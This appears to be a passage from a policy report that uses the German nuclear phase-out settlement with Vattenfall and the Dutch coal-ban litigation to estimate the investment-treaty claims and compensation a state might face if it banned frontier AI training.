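| E.ON | 0 | 42.5 | 42.5 |
| All four | 2,285 | 142.5 | 2,427.5 |

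The government valued the lost electricity at €33.22 per megawatt-hour (MWh) before tax. For Vattenfall, the calculation had two parts:

- Vattenfall could no longer use or sell rights to just over 35 million MWh. The government paid the full price for these, about €1,174 million.
- E.ON bought rights to another 13 million MWh at €13.92 each. The government added the remaining €19.30, about €251 million in all.

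E.ON's purchase brought Vattenfall a further €181 million, for a total of €1,606 million. Vattenfall gained less than that, because the deal also reversed earlier sales of Krümmel's production rights to E.ON. The published settlement contract, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Öffentlich-rechtlicher Vertrag über die Zahlung eines finanziellen Ausgleichs aufgrund des beschleunigten Atomausstiegs* (2021), required the company that owned Krümmel to refund what E.ON had paid.

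The court had not told the government how to set the price. Officials estimated the profit a typical operator could have made on each MWh, using market electricity prices and the costs of a working nuclear plant. BMU reports that this came to €23.25 after tax, or €33.22 before tax. Vattenfall was therefore compensated for lost profits on a fixed quantity of electricity, not for the market value of its plants. The companies had applied for about €280 million in compensation for the investments under the 2018 amendment and accepted roughly half.

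### How much did Vattenfall claim?

Published figures for the claim range from €4.4 billion to €7 billion. According to a Deutscher Bundestag paper, the government told parliament the sum was €4,675,903,975.32, plus interest at four percentage points above Libor, a benchmark interest rate. UNCTAD's *Vattenfall v. Germany (II)* rounds this to €4.7 billion.

The lowest figure, €4.4 billion, probably comes from a later version of the claim. It appears in *The Case against Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, an article on the website of McDermott Will & Emery, the law firm then defending Germany. In 2017 the Constitutional Court struck down the nuclear fuel tax, and operators could reclaim what they had paid, as the law firm Gleiss Lutz explains. Both sides in the arbitration then filed new reports on damages. From 2019 Vattenfall reduced its claim several more times, mostly because production rights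 from Krümmel had been sold to E.ON.

*Group action for nuclear phase-out*, a page the campaign group PowerShift published before the settlement, gives €6.1 billion. *Vattenfall vs. Germany*, by the energy specialist Boué (2021), gives a maximum of €7 billion. Interest probably accounts for these higher figures. At 4% a year, compounded and ignoring Libor, €4.7 billion grows to about €6.2 billion in seven years and €6.9 billion in ten.

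Germany's payment equals about 30% of the original claim before interest, but the two sums do not cover the same losses.

### Did the treaty or the constitution produce the payment?

The government and Vattenfall both credited the Constitutional Court for the deal. BMU told a parliamentary committee that the arbitration had no influence on the amount. In Vattenfall's *Understanding to terminate disputes on German nuclear phase out* (2021), chief executive Anna Borg called the deal "a conservative implementation of the court decisions in Germany". Both had an interest in that explanation. The deal needed approval from parliament and a finding by the European Commission that it contained no state aid, and it was easier to defend as compliance with a court than as the price of ending an unpopular arbitration.

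But the terms largely support their account. The government paid only for the two losses that the court had identified, not for the production that Vattenfall lost when parliament canceled the 2010 extension. RWE, which had no treaty claim, received the same €33.22 per MWh as Vattenfall, so Vattenfall got no higher price for dropping its arbitration.

The arbitration may still have raised the price for both companies. The court had objected to unequal treatment, so the government could hardly have offered Vattenfall more than RWE. If the arbitration made officials more generous, RWE would have benefited too. Officials had room to be generous because the court had not required compensation at full value, and the amount depended heavily on the method they chose. At E.ON's price of €13.92, the government would have owed Vattenfall only about €490 million, though that figure was never realistic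 because E.ON, as the only buyer, could offer a low price.

The treaty claim may have had more influence on the timing. The court published its second ruling on November 12, 2020, and the damages hearing began nine days later, so the government was under pressure from both when it negotiated the deal. It also wanted to end every dispute at once, and the contract required the companies to drop all their cases, including the arbitration, and give up further claims. *Germany agrees to pay energy companies over 2 billion euros* (Amelang, 2021) quotes Jochen Flasbarth, a senior official in the environment ministry, who said the price was significantly lower than the sum at stake in Washington. Officials were evidently comparing the price with the treaty claim, even if the claim did not determine the amount.

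Germany would have owed Vattenfall compensation even without the ICSID case, and RWE's settlement suggests that the sum would have been substantial. The payment is therefore weak evidence of what the tribunal would have awarded under the ECT.

Boué argues that Germany paid far too much. He says investors usually inflate their claims, and Vattenfall could not have expected much more than €1.4 billion even if it had won. He also thinks Vattenfall might have been unable to enforce an award. Two days before the government announced the deal, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice had concluded that the intra-EU objection also applies under the ECT, and Germany could have waited for the court's decision.

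Boué was right about the direction of EU law, because the EU Court of Justice took the same position in *Komstroy* six months later. But Vattenfall might still have been able to enforce an ICSID award outside the EU. More importantly, Boué treats the payment as a settlement of the treaty claim and does not discuss Germany's Constitutional Court, whose rulings obliged Germany to act regardless of the outcome of the ICSID arbitration. A better argument that Germany overpaid is that the Constitutional Court allowed compensation below full value and the government chose a generous method of calculating it. Amelang reports that the environmental group BUND also called the compensation much too high.

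### What a training ban would share

Like the nuclear phase-out, a training ban would be a general law that ended a legal activity because of its risks, and governments might also adopt it after an accident abroad. In the German court's view, parliament may respond to changed public attitudes even without new evidence of danger. That view would help a government defend a training ban in Germany, but investment tribunals and American courts would not have to follow it.

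A state could also repeat Germany's mistake by passing a law that guarantees AI campuses the right to train frontier models for ten years, then banning training four months later. Under the German approach, it would have to compensate owners for money they spent in those four months because of the guarantee, but not for ten years of expected profits.

Germany's larger payments were for production rights that companies could not use. A training ban would have a parallel only if the state had given laboratories similar rights, such as a fixed amount of computation to use for training before the ban begins. If the state then brought the date forward, a laboratory with finished data centers could use its whole allowance, while one whose site was still under construction could not. The second laboratory would be in Vattenfall's position. Most data centers have no such legal allowance, so a ban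 would end an activity that the law had never guaranteed.

The damage would also differ, because Krümmel and Brunsbüttel could not produce any electricity after August 2011, whereas a data center's owner could still sell inference under version A of the ban.

A Gulf state's fund might also have trouble bringing a constitutional complaint in Germany, because the Federal Constitutional Court normally does not hear complaints from state-owned companies. The court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* (2016) made an exception for Vattenfall, partly because its owner was an EU member state and EU law protects the freedom to set up businesses in other member states. A German data center company wholly owned by the Emirati state could not rely on that reason and might have to depend on the investment treaty between Germany and the UAE.

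Vattenfall could also pursue its constitutional complaint and its arbitration at the same time, and it gained from the complaint while the arbitration was still pending. A Bahraini fund with a campus in Texas would have to choose between the American courts and arbitration.

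## What became of the claims over the Dutch coal ban?

The German energy companies RWE and Uniper have won no compensation for the Netherlands' 2019 ban on burning coal for electricity. They withdrew their treaty claims before any tribunal ruled on the merits. The Dutch courts also ruled against them, mainly because the companies should have expected restrictions on coal when they invested. The Netherlands did award money to plants that had to close or cut production at short notice, and a training ban might be more like those measures than like the coal ban.

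### The 2019 law

The ban took effect on December 20, 2019. It prohibits burning coal to generate electricity, but owners may keep their power stations open and use another fuel, such as biomass. The date from which the ban applies to each plant depends on the plant's efficiency. The law provides no general compensation, but the minister may compensate an operator that shows the ban affects it disproportionately compared with other coal operators.

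The table also covers a separate cap on coal-fired production, which the government introduced in 2022.

| Plant | Owner | Ban applies from | Compensation for the ban | Compensation for the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hemweg | Vattenfall | January 2020 | €52.5 million | None |
| Amer | RWE | January 2025 | None | None |
| Eemshaven | RWE | January 2030 | None | €331.8 million |
| Maasvlakte | Uniper | January 2030 | None | €165.3 million |
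| Rotterdam | Onyx | January 2030 | None, but Onyx turned down an offer to close early | None |

### Payments for short notice

Vattenfall had to close its Hemweg plant within weeks of the law's adoption, while the other four plants had five to ten years to prepare, according to EU Reporter's *Commission approves compensation for early closure of coal fired power plant*. The government paid Vattenfall €52.5 million for this unequal treatment. Wolters Kluwer's *Can the Commission declare a measure compatible* reports that the government said independent experts had calculated the amount.

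The payment then caused a dispute over EU state aid. The European Commission approved the payment in May 2020 without deciding whether it was aid. The Netherlands sued, and the EU's General Court annulled the approval in November 2022, according to Agence Europe's *EU General Court clarifies procedure for declaring public aid is compatible*. An EU government that wanted to compensate data center owners might face the same questions about state aid.

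The government also invited coal plants to apply for a subsidy to close voluntarily, and only Onyx applied. NL Times' *Environmental organizations pleased by Rotterdam coal plant's closure* (2021) reports that the government offered it up to €212.5 million. The environmental group Milieudefensie questioned the offer because Onyx's owner had bought the plant in 2019, when coal clearly had a limited future. Onyx turned the money down in March 2022, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister voor Klimaat en Energie* (2022), a minister's letter to the lower house of the Dutch parliament.

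By then the production cap also applied. It was due to last until the end of 2024, and the government had promised compensation for it. The owners of the three newest plants applied for about €1.9 billion, mostly for 2022, according to a later letter to the Tweede Kamer. The government withdrew the cap early, which reduced the compensation.

The final awards appear in the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister van Klimaat en Groene Groei* (2024). RWE and Uniper were to receive about €497 million between them, including interest, once the European Commission had ruled on state aid. Onyx received nothing because the ministry concluded that the company had lost income through its own decision to prolong unnecessary maintenance.

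RWE and Uniper received almost half a billion euros for the temporary cap but nothing for the permanent ban. The amount was partly due to high electricity prices in 2022, which made lost production unusually valuable. The cap also took effect quickly, while the ban gave these two plants ten years' notice.

### The arbitrations

RWE and Uniper filed claims at ICSID in 2021 under the Energy Charter Treaty (ECT). DutchNews.nl's *RWE and Uniper lose damages claim for coal plant closure* (2022) puts RWE's claim at €1.4 billion and Uniper's at €1 billion.

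Both companies are German, so the Netherlands raised the intra-EU objection in the German courts as well as at ICSID. On September 1, 2022, a court in Cologne ruled that the two arbitrations were contrary to EU law, and both companies appealed.

Uniper withdrew its arbitration on December 20, 2022, before the appeal was decided. Germany's rescue package required the company to drop the case, according to a March letter, the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister voor Klimaat en Energie* (2023). The Netherlands asked the tribunal to make Uniper pay the costs. The tribunal refused, because no general rule requires a party that withdraws to pay.

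RWE's case had been suspended since October 2022 to await the German appeal. On July 27, 2023, Germany's Federal Court of Justice agreed with the Cologne court that the ECT's arbitration clause could not support these claims. It rejected a separate Dutch request to extend the ruling to any future arbitrations by the two companies. In an October letter, the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister voor Klimaat en Energie* (2023), the minister acknowledged that the judgment did not automatically end RWE's case, because ICSID tribunals decide their own jurisdiction. RWE still withdrew its case that month.

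No tribunal decided whether the coal ban breached the ECT, so the €2.4 billion that the companies claimed doesn't show what a tribunal would have awarded. Neither withdrawal is much evidence of how strong the case was. Uniper withdrew because of its bailout, and RWE withdrew after losing on a point of EU law that would not affect a Japanese or Emirati investor.

The Netherlands still had to pay for its defense. *Vragen van het lid Van Raan (PvdD)* (Van Raan and Jetten, 2023), an exchange between a member of parliament and the energy minister, lists costs totaling about €3.6 million for the RWE arbitration and €1.8 million for Uniper's. These figures run to April 2023 and exclude the arbitrators' fees. More than €1.4 million went to a firm of damages experts, although neither case reached a ruling on damages. Germany spent almost five times as much on Vattenfall's nuclear case, which went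 through full hearings. After the first round in the Dutch courts, the judges ordered Uniper to pay the state €20,196 in costs, though such awards cover only a fixed part of a party's lawyers' fees.

### What the Dutch courts had to decide

RWE and Uniper also sued the Dutch state in The Hague. They accepted that the state could ban coal to protect the climate, but argued that it had to compensate them under the right to property in the first protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights.

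Under that protocol, a state that deprives an owner of property must normally pay compensation. A state that only regulates how the owner uses the property need not, but it must strike a "fair balance" between the public interest and the owner's rights, without placing an individual and excessive burden on the owner. Whether the state offered compensation is one of several factors in assessing that balance.

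The District Court rejected the claims on November 30, 2022. GAVC Law's *Dutch court denies RWE Uniper damages for coal phase out* (2022) notes that commercial judges, not environmental specialists, decided the cases, which makes it harder to dismiss the result as the work of activists. The court held that an international company should know about developments that could lead to restrictions on its business. It added that companies should be especially alert if society is debating whether their activity should be allowed at all, a passage the minister later quoted to the Tweede Kamer. The same reasoning could apply to companies that build sites for frontier training.

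The Hague Court of Appeal heard the appeals over Amer, Eemshaven and Maasvlakte together in January 2025. On June 24, 2025, it ruled for the state over Amer and Maasvlakte. In both judgments it weighed four factors:

- how severely the ban interfered with the owner's property;
- how far the owner could have foreseen such a measure when it invested;
- how much time the owner had before the ban applied;
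- how effective the ban was.

The owner had to prove the facts behind its claim.

### Amer: a plant that had already changed fuel

Amer opened as a coal plant in 1993, and RWE acquired it in 2009 by buying the Dutch company Essent. RWE then converted the plant to biomass in stages, with €2.3 billion in government support. It ran on about 80% biomass when the coal ban became law and on 100% when the ban began to apply to it in January 2025.

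RWE nevertheless argued that the ban had deprived it of the plant. The government intended to end the biomass subsidy in 2027, and RWE said that coal would then be the only profitable fuel. Without coal, it would have to close a plant that could technically have run until 2033. RWE had told the District Court that its loss was €62 million.

In its Amer judgment (Gerechtshof Den Haag, 2025), the Court of Appeal held that the coal ban regulated RWE's property rather than depriving RWE of it. The ban only prevented a working biomass plant from switching back to coal. If the plant closed in 2027, the main cause would be the end of the subsidy, which RWE had not challenged in this case. The court considered the interference moderate at most even if the plant did close, because Amer had been running since 1993 and had only a few years left.

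A data center owner could have the same difficulty proving causation. Suppose a campus moved most of its capacity to inference before a training ban and then lost money when inference prices fell. The owner might argue that it could have survived by returning to training. Under the reasoning in Amer, the ban would have removed a fallback, and a court would attribute most of the loss to the market.

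### Maasvlakte: a new plant that might have to close

Uniper's plant on the Maasvlakte, part of the port of Rotterdam, is a better test of how much an owner can lose without compensation. It cost about €1.6 billion, began producing electricity in 2014 and officially opened in 2016. It still runs mostly on coal. Uniper said no other fuel would be profitable, so the ban would force the plant to close in 2030, about 15 years after it opened.

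The Court of Appeal held that Uniper had not shown with enough certainty that converting the plant was impossible (Gerechtshof Den Haag, 2025). Its doubts rested partly on Uniper's own publications. The company had told investors that its coal sites had good locations, useful infrastructure and a future in low-carbon energy, and it had won EU support for a hydrogen project on the Maasvlakte.

The court then considered what would follow if the plant did close. It applied a test the Dutch Supreme Court had used in 2016 in a case about a ban on fur farming. Under that test, a measure that ends a business is not expropriation if the owner keeps any economic interest in the assets or any meaningful use for them. Uniper had a lease of more than 79 years on an attractive site, and had recently built a large energy storage system on neighboring land. The lease allowed only a coal or biomass plant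 and related activities, but the court thought the port authority might well agree to change it.

This test is very hard for an owner to meet. A data center that had to close would usually still have land, a building and a grid connection, so even version B of a training ban would probably count as regulation under Dutch law. Uniper's experience also suggests that what owners tell shareholders can weaken their claims. A company that had advertised its campus as equally suitable for training and inference would struggle to prove that a training ban had made the campus worthless.

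The ban was not expropriation, but the court assumed in Uniper's favor that the plant would close, which made the interference very serious. The state argued that coal would be unprofitable by 2030 anyway, but the court found this unproven. Uniper still lost, because of what the government had said before the company invested.

### Six years of warnings

Uniper made its final decision to build in April 2009, and RWE bought Amer that autumn. The court reviewed official statements on coal from 2003 onward, some of them encouraging. In 2003 a minister wrote that anyone considering building a coal plant needed to be sure it could still run 15 years later. In 2004 he said he had no objection to new coal plants on climate grounds.

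Later statements added conditions. In a 2005 energy report, the government warned that a coal plant built then could last until about 2050, by which time it would no longer be allowed to emit CO<sub>2</sub>. In 2007 the environment minister told parliament that emissions from coal plants would eventually be incompatible with Dutch climate goals. She wanted plants to capture their CO<sub>2</sub> and store it underground, and hoped to make this compulsory within ten years.

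In 2008 Uniper's predecessor wrote to Rotterdam's city government that it expected to capture CO<sub>2</sub> at full scale by 2020 if the infrastructure was ready. RWE announced similar plans for its Eemshaven plant. Neither company went on to capture CO<sub>2</sub> at full scale at these plants.

The court held that Uniper could have expected a ban on coal as one possible measure, even though no minister had threatened a complete ban before the companies invested. Uniper should have realized that the government might find another way to end the emissions if carbon capture failed. The court relied on a 2018 judgment of the European Court of Human Rights about an Irish mussel company. Ireland had temporarily closed a harbor to mussel fishing after the European Commission began proceedings against the country. The company should have allowed for some interruption, even though it could not have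 known exactly what would happen.

The court gave little weight to two arguments that data center owners would probably make too. Uniper had a permit with no end date, but the court held that this did not entitle it to emit large amounts of CO<sub>2</sub> for the plant's whole life. Uniper also argued that the government had encouraged it to build. The court replied that this support had been conditional on deep cuts in emissions. It found that Uniper had bet on ministers putting cheap and reliable electricity first if carbon capture failed, and so treated the loss as an ordinary business risk.

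The remaining factors helped the state less. Parliament had given Uniper the longest transition that Dutch climate obligations allowed, which counted somewhat in the state's favor. The companies argued that the ban would be less effective because foreign plants would replace some of the lost electricity and other polluters could use the emission permits the companies no longer needed. The court accepted that this might weaken the ban, but held that governments have wide discretion over climate policy and that the ban still did some good. The companies also complained that the state had not properly studied how the law would affect them. The court agreed that the state had a duty to study this, but held that failing to would not by itself entitle the companies to compensation.

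RWE's Eemshaven plant is much more like Maasvlakte than like Amer. Both are newer coal plants, and several of the official statements the court cited were about proposals for new plants like Eemshaven. The Maasvlakte judgment is therefore the better guide to RWE's largest claim.

Public reports do not show whether either company has asked the Supreme Court to review the judgments. Parties in Dutch civil cases normally have three months to do so. The Supreme Court would review the legal reasoning but not the facts, so the findings about what the government had said before 2009 would be difficult to overturn.

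### Would a data center owner do better?

The Dutch courts did not decide what the Energy Charter Treaty requires. Uniper did not base its appeal on the treaty, though it suggested that a breach of the treaty was a sign that the balance was unfair. The court set that argument aside because Uniper had not explained how the treaty's test differed. An investment tribunal could still find the courts' reasoning useful, because foreseeability and proportionality also matter in treaty claims.

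The table compares the two plants with an invented training campus in the Netherlands. The campus opens in 2027 and loses the right to train in 2029, a few months after parliament passes the law.

| | Amer | Maasvlakte | Training campus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age when the ban applies | 32 years | About 15 years | 2 years |
| Time between law and ban | 5 years | 10 years | A few months |
| Remaining use | Biomass, while it pays | Uncertain, but the land keeps its value | Inference |
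| Official warnings before investment | Repeated and specific to coal | Repeated and specific to coal | Few, and mostly about safety rules |

The state's best argument would be that the owner could still sell inference. Inference is a more obvious alternative than biomass was for Maasvlakte, because training chips can usually run it without a costly conversion. If the campus found inference customers quickly, a Dutch court would probably consider the interference moderate and reject the claim. The owner of a remote site with no customers would have a better case.

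A data center owner would have a stronger argument than the coal plant owners that it had not been warned. Dutch ministers had spoken specifically about coal power over several years, and had named both the problem and the remedy they expected. Most warnings about frontier AI have come from researchers and the heads of AI companies, while governments have competed to attract data centers and seldom said that training must end if some safety technology is not developed. The District Court's remark about activities under public debate would help the state, but the Court of Appeal relied mainly on clear statements by the government itself. If a state now began saying publicly that frontier training might have to stop, it would strengthen its defense against later investors, but not against those who had already built.

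The age of the assets also favors the owner, though this depends on which assets it holds. AI chips lose much of their value within a few years, so an owner that could use them for five more years would lose little on them, while one given a few months' notice could lose most of what it had paid. The building and the grid connection last much longer but are easier to use for something else.

A government that banned training because it feared an imminent disaster could hardly wait five or ten years. Its ban would resemble the closure of Hemweg or the production cap, and the Netherlands compensated owners for both. The payments were government decisions rather than court rulings, so they are only modest evidence of what the law requires. An owner could still cite them to show that a European state treated sudden restrictions differently from gradual ones.

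Finally, an investor with a usable treaty would usually need to show only substantial deprivation to prove expropriation, which is an easier test than the one Uniper faced. In the earlier example, a remote campus fell in value from $10 billion to $500 million. A Dutch court applying the fur-farming test could reject that claim because the owner still had useful land.

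## How large could the claims and the payments be?

A foreign investor with a $5 billion stake in an AI data center might claim about $2 billion if a training ban still allowed inference (version A), and up to $5 billion if the site had to close (version B). If the state paid the same share of the claim as Germany paid Vattenfall, it would pay about $0.6 billion under version A or $1.5 billion under version B. If the claim ended as RWE's and Uniper's claims over the Dutch coal ban did, the state would pay nothing. The rules on damages are fairly settled, but every figure for a training ban depends on assumptions about the site and on analogies with other industries.

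### How tribunals measure the loss

Most older investment treaties specify compensation only for expropriation, for which the investor receives the fair market value of what it lost. For other breaches, tribunals apply the customary rule of full reparation. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, held in 1928 that reparation must, as far as possible, "wipe out all the consequences of the illegal act". According to UNCTAD's *Compensation and Damages in Investor-State Dispute Settlement Proceedings* (2024), tribunals tend to start from market value for these other breaches too.

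The owner's loss is what its stake would have been worth without the breach minus what it is worth with the breach, both measured on the same date. The value with the breach includes whatever the owner can still earn from inference or from selling the chips, land and power rights. If the stake would have been worth $5 billion without the breach and is worth $3 billion with it, the loss is $2 billion.

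The valuation date matters more for a data center than for a mine because chips lose value quickly. Suppose a campus was worth $5 billion on the day of the ban but, even without the ban, would have been worth only $3.5 billion two years later. If a tribunal used the later date, the owner could not claim the $1.5 billion lost to ordinary aging. Tribunals usually value expropriated property just before the state takes it, which would help the owner.

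The loss must also come from the breach, not from the ban as a whole. Suppose a tribunal decides that the state was free to ban training but should have given a year's notice. The stake would have been worth $3.4 billion with notice and is worth $3 billion without it. The breach therefore accounts for only $400 million of the $2 billion the owner lost to the ban. UNCTAD criticizes tribunals for starting from an investment's full market value even where a state may have broken only a procedural duty, so an owner might recover more than the breach cost it.

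Owners must take reasonable steps to limit their losses. If an owner rejected an inference company's offer to rent the campus and left it empty while pursuing a claim against the state, the tribunal should deduct the lost rent from the award. A tribunal can also reduce the award if the owner's conduct contributed to the loss.

An investor can win compensation even if it made a profit overall. In Watkins v. Spain, investors bought a portfolio of wind farms for €91 million in 2011 and sold it for €133 million in 2016, and the tribunal still awarded them €77 million. *Ending Investor-State Dispute Settlement Mechanisms* (Mehranvar, 2026) cites the case as an example of the system's excesses. But the award follows from the rule for calculating damages, which compares the investor's position with what it would have been without the breach. A data center fund that sold its campus at a profit after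 a ban could argue that the campus would have sold for more without the ban.

### Future income or money spent?

A recent sale is usually the best evidence of what a data center was worth. Buyers have paid billions for data center companies, so a tribunal might have comparable prices to work from. It would need to adjust them, because a campus with a 15-year inference contract could sell for a very different price from one that a single laboratory rents for training.

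When there is no good comparison, investors usually ask for a discounted cash flow (DCF) valuation. An expert estimates the cash the site would have earned each year after costs, divides the amount for year t by (1 + r)<sup>t</sup>, where r is the discount rate, and adds up the results. Later years' cash is discounted because future money is worth less and may never arrive.

The value of a data center campus depends heavily on the discount rate and on how long the income is assumed to last. A campus that earns $1 billion a year for ten years is worth about $6.7 billion at a discount rate of 8%, but about $5 billion at 15%. If the state's expert accepts the 8% rate but assumes that the income stops after five years because the chips will be obsolete, the value falls to about $4 billion. Both sides could defend their figures, since nobody has a long record of what AI chips earn in their later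 years.

The UN's International Law Commission has warned that discounted cash flow (DCF) valuation relies on speculative assumptions, particularly when a business has no record of profits. The owner of a new data center may therefore recover only what it spent, as Bear Creek did for its unbuilt silver mine in Peru.

Some tribunals have been less cautious. In Tethyan Copper v. Pakistan, the arbitrators used expected income to award more than $4 billion for a mine still at the planning stage. In Rockhopper v. Italy, the investor won almost $200 million for an oil project that never received its operating permits. The owner of an unfinished campus would cite both awards. Its argument would be strongest if it had already signed a long lease with a tenant that could afford the rent, because the lease would reduce the guesswork about future customers.

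The amount an investor spent can exceed what its assets are now worth. UNCTAD notes that the "sunk costs" approach, unlike one based on accounting values, ignores depreciation. If an owner bought chips for $3 billion and they were worth $1.5 billion two years later, the owner might prefer to claim the $3 billion. The state would ask the tribunal to value the chips at the cost of replacing them with others of the same age.

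The forum can affect the size of an award as much as the method used to calculate it. Shareholders of the Russian oil company Yukos won about $50 billion from investment tribunals, roughly 44% of what they had claimed. The European Court of Human Rights applied the same rule of full reparation to the same events and ordered Russia to pay about €1.9 billion, less than 5% of the claim before it. Yukos is an extreme case, but a data center owner that relied on the European right to property, as RWE and Uniper did in the Dutch courts, should probably expect less than it would claim in arbitration.

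### From foreign capital to a payment

A government that wanted to estimate its exposure before adopting a ban could do so in five steps:

1. Add up the value of the foreign-owned stakes in the affected sites.
2. Keep only the part that belongs to investors with a treaty they can use.
3. Multiply by the share of value that the ban would destroy. This gives the likely claims.
4. Multiply by the chance that the state would lose or settle.
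5. Multiply by the share of the claim that it would then pay.

Suppose foreign investors hold $100 billion of stakes, a treaty covers 10% of them, and the ban destroys 40% of their value. The likely claims are $4 billion. If the state has a 25% chance of losing and would then pay 30% of the claims, the average payment is $300 million. These percentages are invented, but the example shows why treaty coverage matters so much. If a treaty covered half of the stakes and nothing else changed, the average payment would be $1.5 billion.

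The table applies the method to one covered stake, using ratios of payments to claims from the German nuclear phase-out and the Dutch coal ban. Vattenfall claimed €4.7 billion, the figure UNCTAD uses, and received €1.425 billion, or about 30%. RWE claimed €1.4 billion and Uniper €1 billion, and neither claim produced a payment. Including them brings the total claimed to €7.1 billion and the pooled ratio to about 20%.

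| | Version A: inference allowed | Version B: site closed |
|---|---|---|
| Value before the ban | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Value after the ban | $3 billion | $0 |
| Claim | $2 billion | $5 billion |
| Payment at Vattenfall's ratio (30%) | $0.6 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Payment at the pooled ratio (20%) | $0.4 billion | $1 billion |
| Payment if the claim ends like the Dutch ones | $0 | $0 |

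The version B column is for an owner that recovers nothing by selling the site and chips, so $5 billion is the most the owner could claim before interest. If the owner sold them for $1 billion, the claim would fall to $4 billion, and the payment at Vattenfall's ratio would fall to $1.2 billion.

The ratios already reflect the chance that an investor gets nothing, so they replace both steps 4 and 5. Adjusting them for the chance of losing would count that risk twice.

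### Why three claims cannot yield a forecast

Three claims would be a small sample even if they were good comparisons. RWE's and Uniper's claims arose from the same Dutch law, so the sample covers only two government decisions. The pooled ratio would be zero without Vattenfall's claim and 30% without the Dutch claims.

No tribunal decided whether any of the three claims was justified, and the reasons for their outcomes are little help in predicting how a tribunal would treat a Japanese or Emirati investor's claim over a training ban.

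The investors also chose the amounts they claimed, and a higher claim lowers the ratio without changing the payment. Vattenfall's ratio is 33% if its claim was €4.3 billion, the figure Quinn Emanuel gives, and 20% if it was €7 billion, Boué's maximum. A data center owner that doubled its claim by using optimistic forecasts would not double its likely award.

The ratios are least useful for version C, in which the state takes the chips and would normally have to pay their market value. An owner that lost $2.5 billion of chips could reasonably expect close to $2.5 billion, but applying the ratios would give too low an estimate, $500 million to $750 million.

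### What the wider record adds

The full set of treaty cases is much larger, although few of them resemble a dispute over a training ban. States won 38% of the cases concluded by the end of 2025, and investors won compensation in 29%, according to UNCTAD's *World Investment Report 2026* (2026). The parties settled 17%, usually on confidential terms, and another 13% ended without a decision or a known settlement. In the remaining 3%, the tribunal found a breach but awarded no money.

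Investors that win usually receive much less than they asked for. UNCTAD's *Recent trends in investor–State arbitration cases* (2025) puts the average at about 25% of the claim. The table shows the amounts for 2015 to 2024, without interest.

| | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed | $981.8 million | $162.4 million |
| Awarded to winning investors | $233.9 million | $40 million |

The averages are far above the medians because a few awards are very large. About one winning investor in 20 receives $1 billion or more. A claim over a big AI campus would be among the largest ever brought, so the median award of $40 million is a poor guide to what the campus's owner might win.

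If investors win 29% of all treaty claims and receive 25% of the amount claimed when they win, they receive roughly 7% of the amount claimed on average. In the worked example, that is about $145 million under version A and $360 million under version B. If settlements pay at the same rate as awards, which nobody can check, the averages rise to about $230 million and $575 million.

In any single case, a government would probably pay either nothing or several hundred million dollars. The average of $145 million per case applies only across many such cases.

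Success rates also vary a lot from year to year. HSF Kramer reports that ICSID tribunals upheld at least part of the investor's claim in 37% of cases decided in the year to June 2026, down from 57% a year earlier. They awarded no damages in 70% of decided cases, compared with 55% over ICSID's history. ICSID decides so few cases a year that these differences could be due to chance. Over its history, about a third of the investors that won damages received more than half of what they claimed, and 22% received less than a tenth.

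Spain's solar and wind disputes may be a better guide to what happens when many investors challenge one policy. By the end of 2024, investors had won 31 of the 43 finished cases (72%), far above the general rate. By the end of 2023, they had won about $1.7 billion in 27 cases. Known claims totaled more than $9 billion in 38 cases. The awards equaled about 19% of known claims, though the two totals cover different sets of cases.

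Investors would probably win less often against a training ban than they did against Spain, because few have been promised anything comparable to Spain's fixed price. But Spain's experience also shows that claims over the same policy tend to succeed or fail together. If ten foreign owners brought separate claims over one training ban, the other nine tribunals would read the first award closely. The total cost would therefore be more likely to be very low or very high than close to the average.

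The claims could also add up to more than the real loss. A shareholder may be able to claim for the fall in the value of its shares, and a lender for a loan that the company can no longer repay, even though both losses come from the closure of the same campus. A government adding up possible claims should check whether any of them overlap.

Mehranvar gives much larger totals for the whole investor-state system. Investors have claimed more than $1.2 trillion from states in the 986 cases with a public figure, and have won or settled for more than $123 billion. Both totals are easy to misread, because Clive Palmer's failed claims against Australia greatly increase the amount claimed, and the Yukos awards account for about $50 billion of the amount won or settled.

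### Interest and legal costs

Interest can change the amount owed more than the choice of valuation method. Tribunals usually order the state to pay interest from the date of the breach until it pays the award, and most compound it. In ConocoPhillips v. Venezuela, the tribunal awarded about $8 billion for a 2007 expropriation, with interest at 5.5% a year. By the award in 2019, the interest had reached $7.5 billion.

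Few older treaties set an interest rate, and tribunals choose very different ones. UNCTAD compares two awards from 2023. In a case against Spain, the tribunal awarded simple interest at about 1.3%, which added 12% to the damages over almost nine years. In a case against Tanzania, the tribunal awarded compound interest at 10.25%, which added 72% in about five and a half years.

Suppose a tribunal awards the investor in the worked example $600 million in damages six years after the ban. With interest at the rate in the Spanish case, the state would owe about $650 million. At the ConocoPhillips rate it would owe about $830 million, and at the Tanzanian rate almost $1.1 billion.

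Lawyers and experts cost much less than a large award, but a state usually has to pay for its own even if it wins. Mehranvar puts the typical cost of defending a case at $5 million or more. Pakistan reportedly bore about $70 million in legal costs in Tethyan, where it had to cover the investor's lawyers as well as its own. Defending ten data center claims could cost a government $50 million at $5 million each, or $250 million if each cost as much as Germany spent on Vattenfall's nuclear case.

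An owner ruined by a training ban might not be able to afford a long arbitration, but outside funders sometimes pay an investor's costs in return for a share of any award. HSF Kramer reports that investors disclosed such funding in 12% of the cases ICSID registered in the year to June 2026.

### Two actual investments

MGX's stake in Aligned shows why the second step of the estimate matters. MGX has no treaty it can use against the United States, so its covered stake is zero, and its treaty claim is zero under every version of the ban. This is true whatever MGX's own share of the $40 billion purchase, which the published reports do not give.

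The result would change only modestly if a Singaporean fund held a similar stake. Suppose the stake was worth $5 billion and a version A ban cut its value by 40%, so the fund could claim $2 billion. The 40% is a high estimate, because many of Aligned's sites do not depend on training. If the defenses in the US–Singapore agreement left the fund a 5% chance of winning, and a win paid 25% of the claim, the average payment would be $25 million. The 5% is a guess, but the chance would have to be many times higher for the average to approach the $600 million that applying Vattenfall's ratio would give.

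An Emirati investor in the planned French campus, which would cost €30 billion to €50 billion, would be in a stronger position because it could use the France–UAE treaty.

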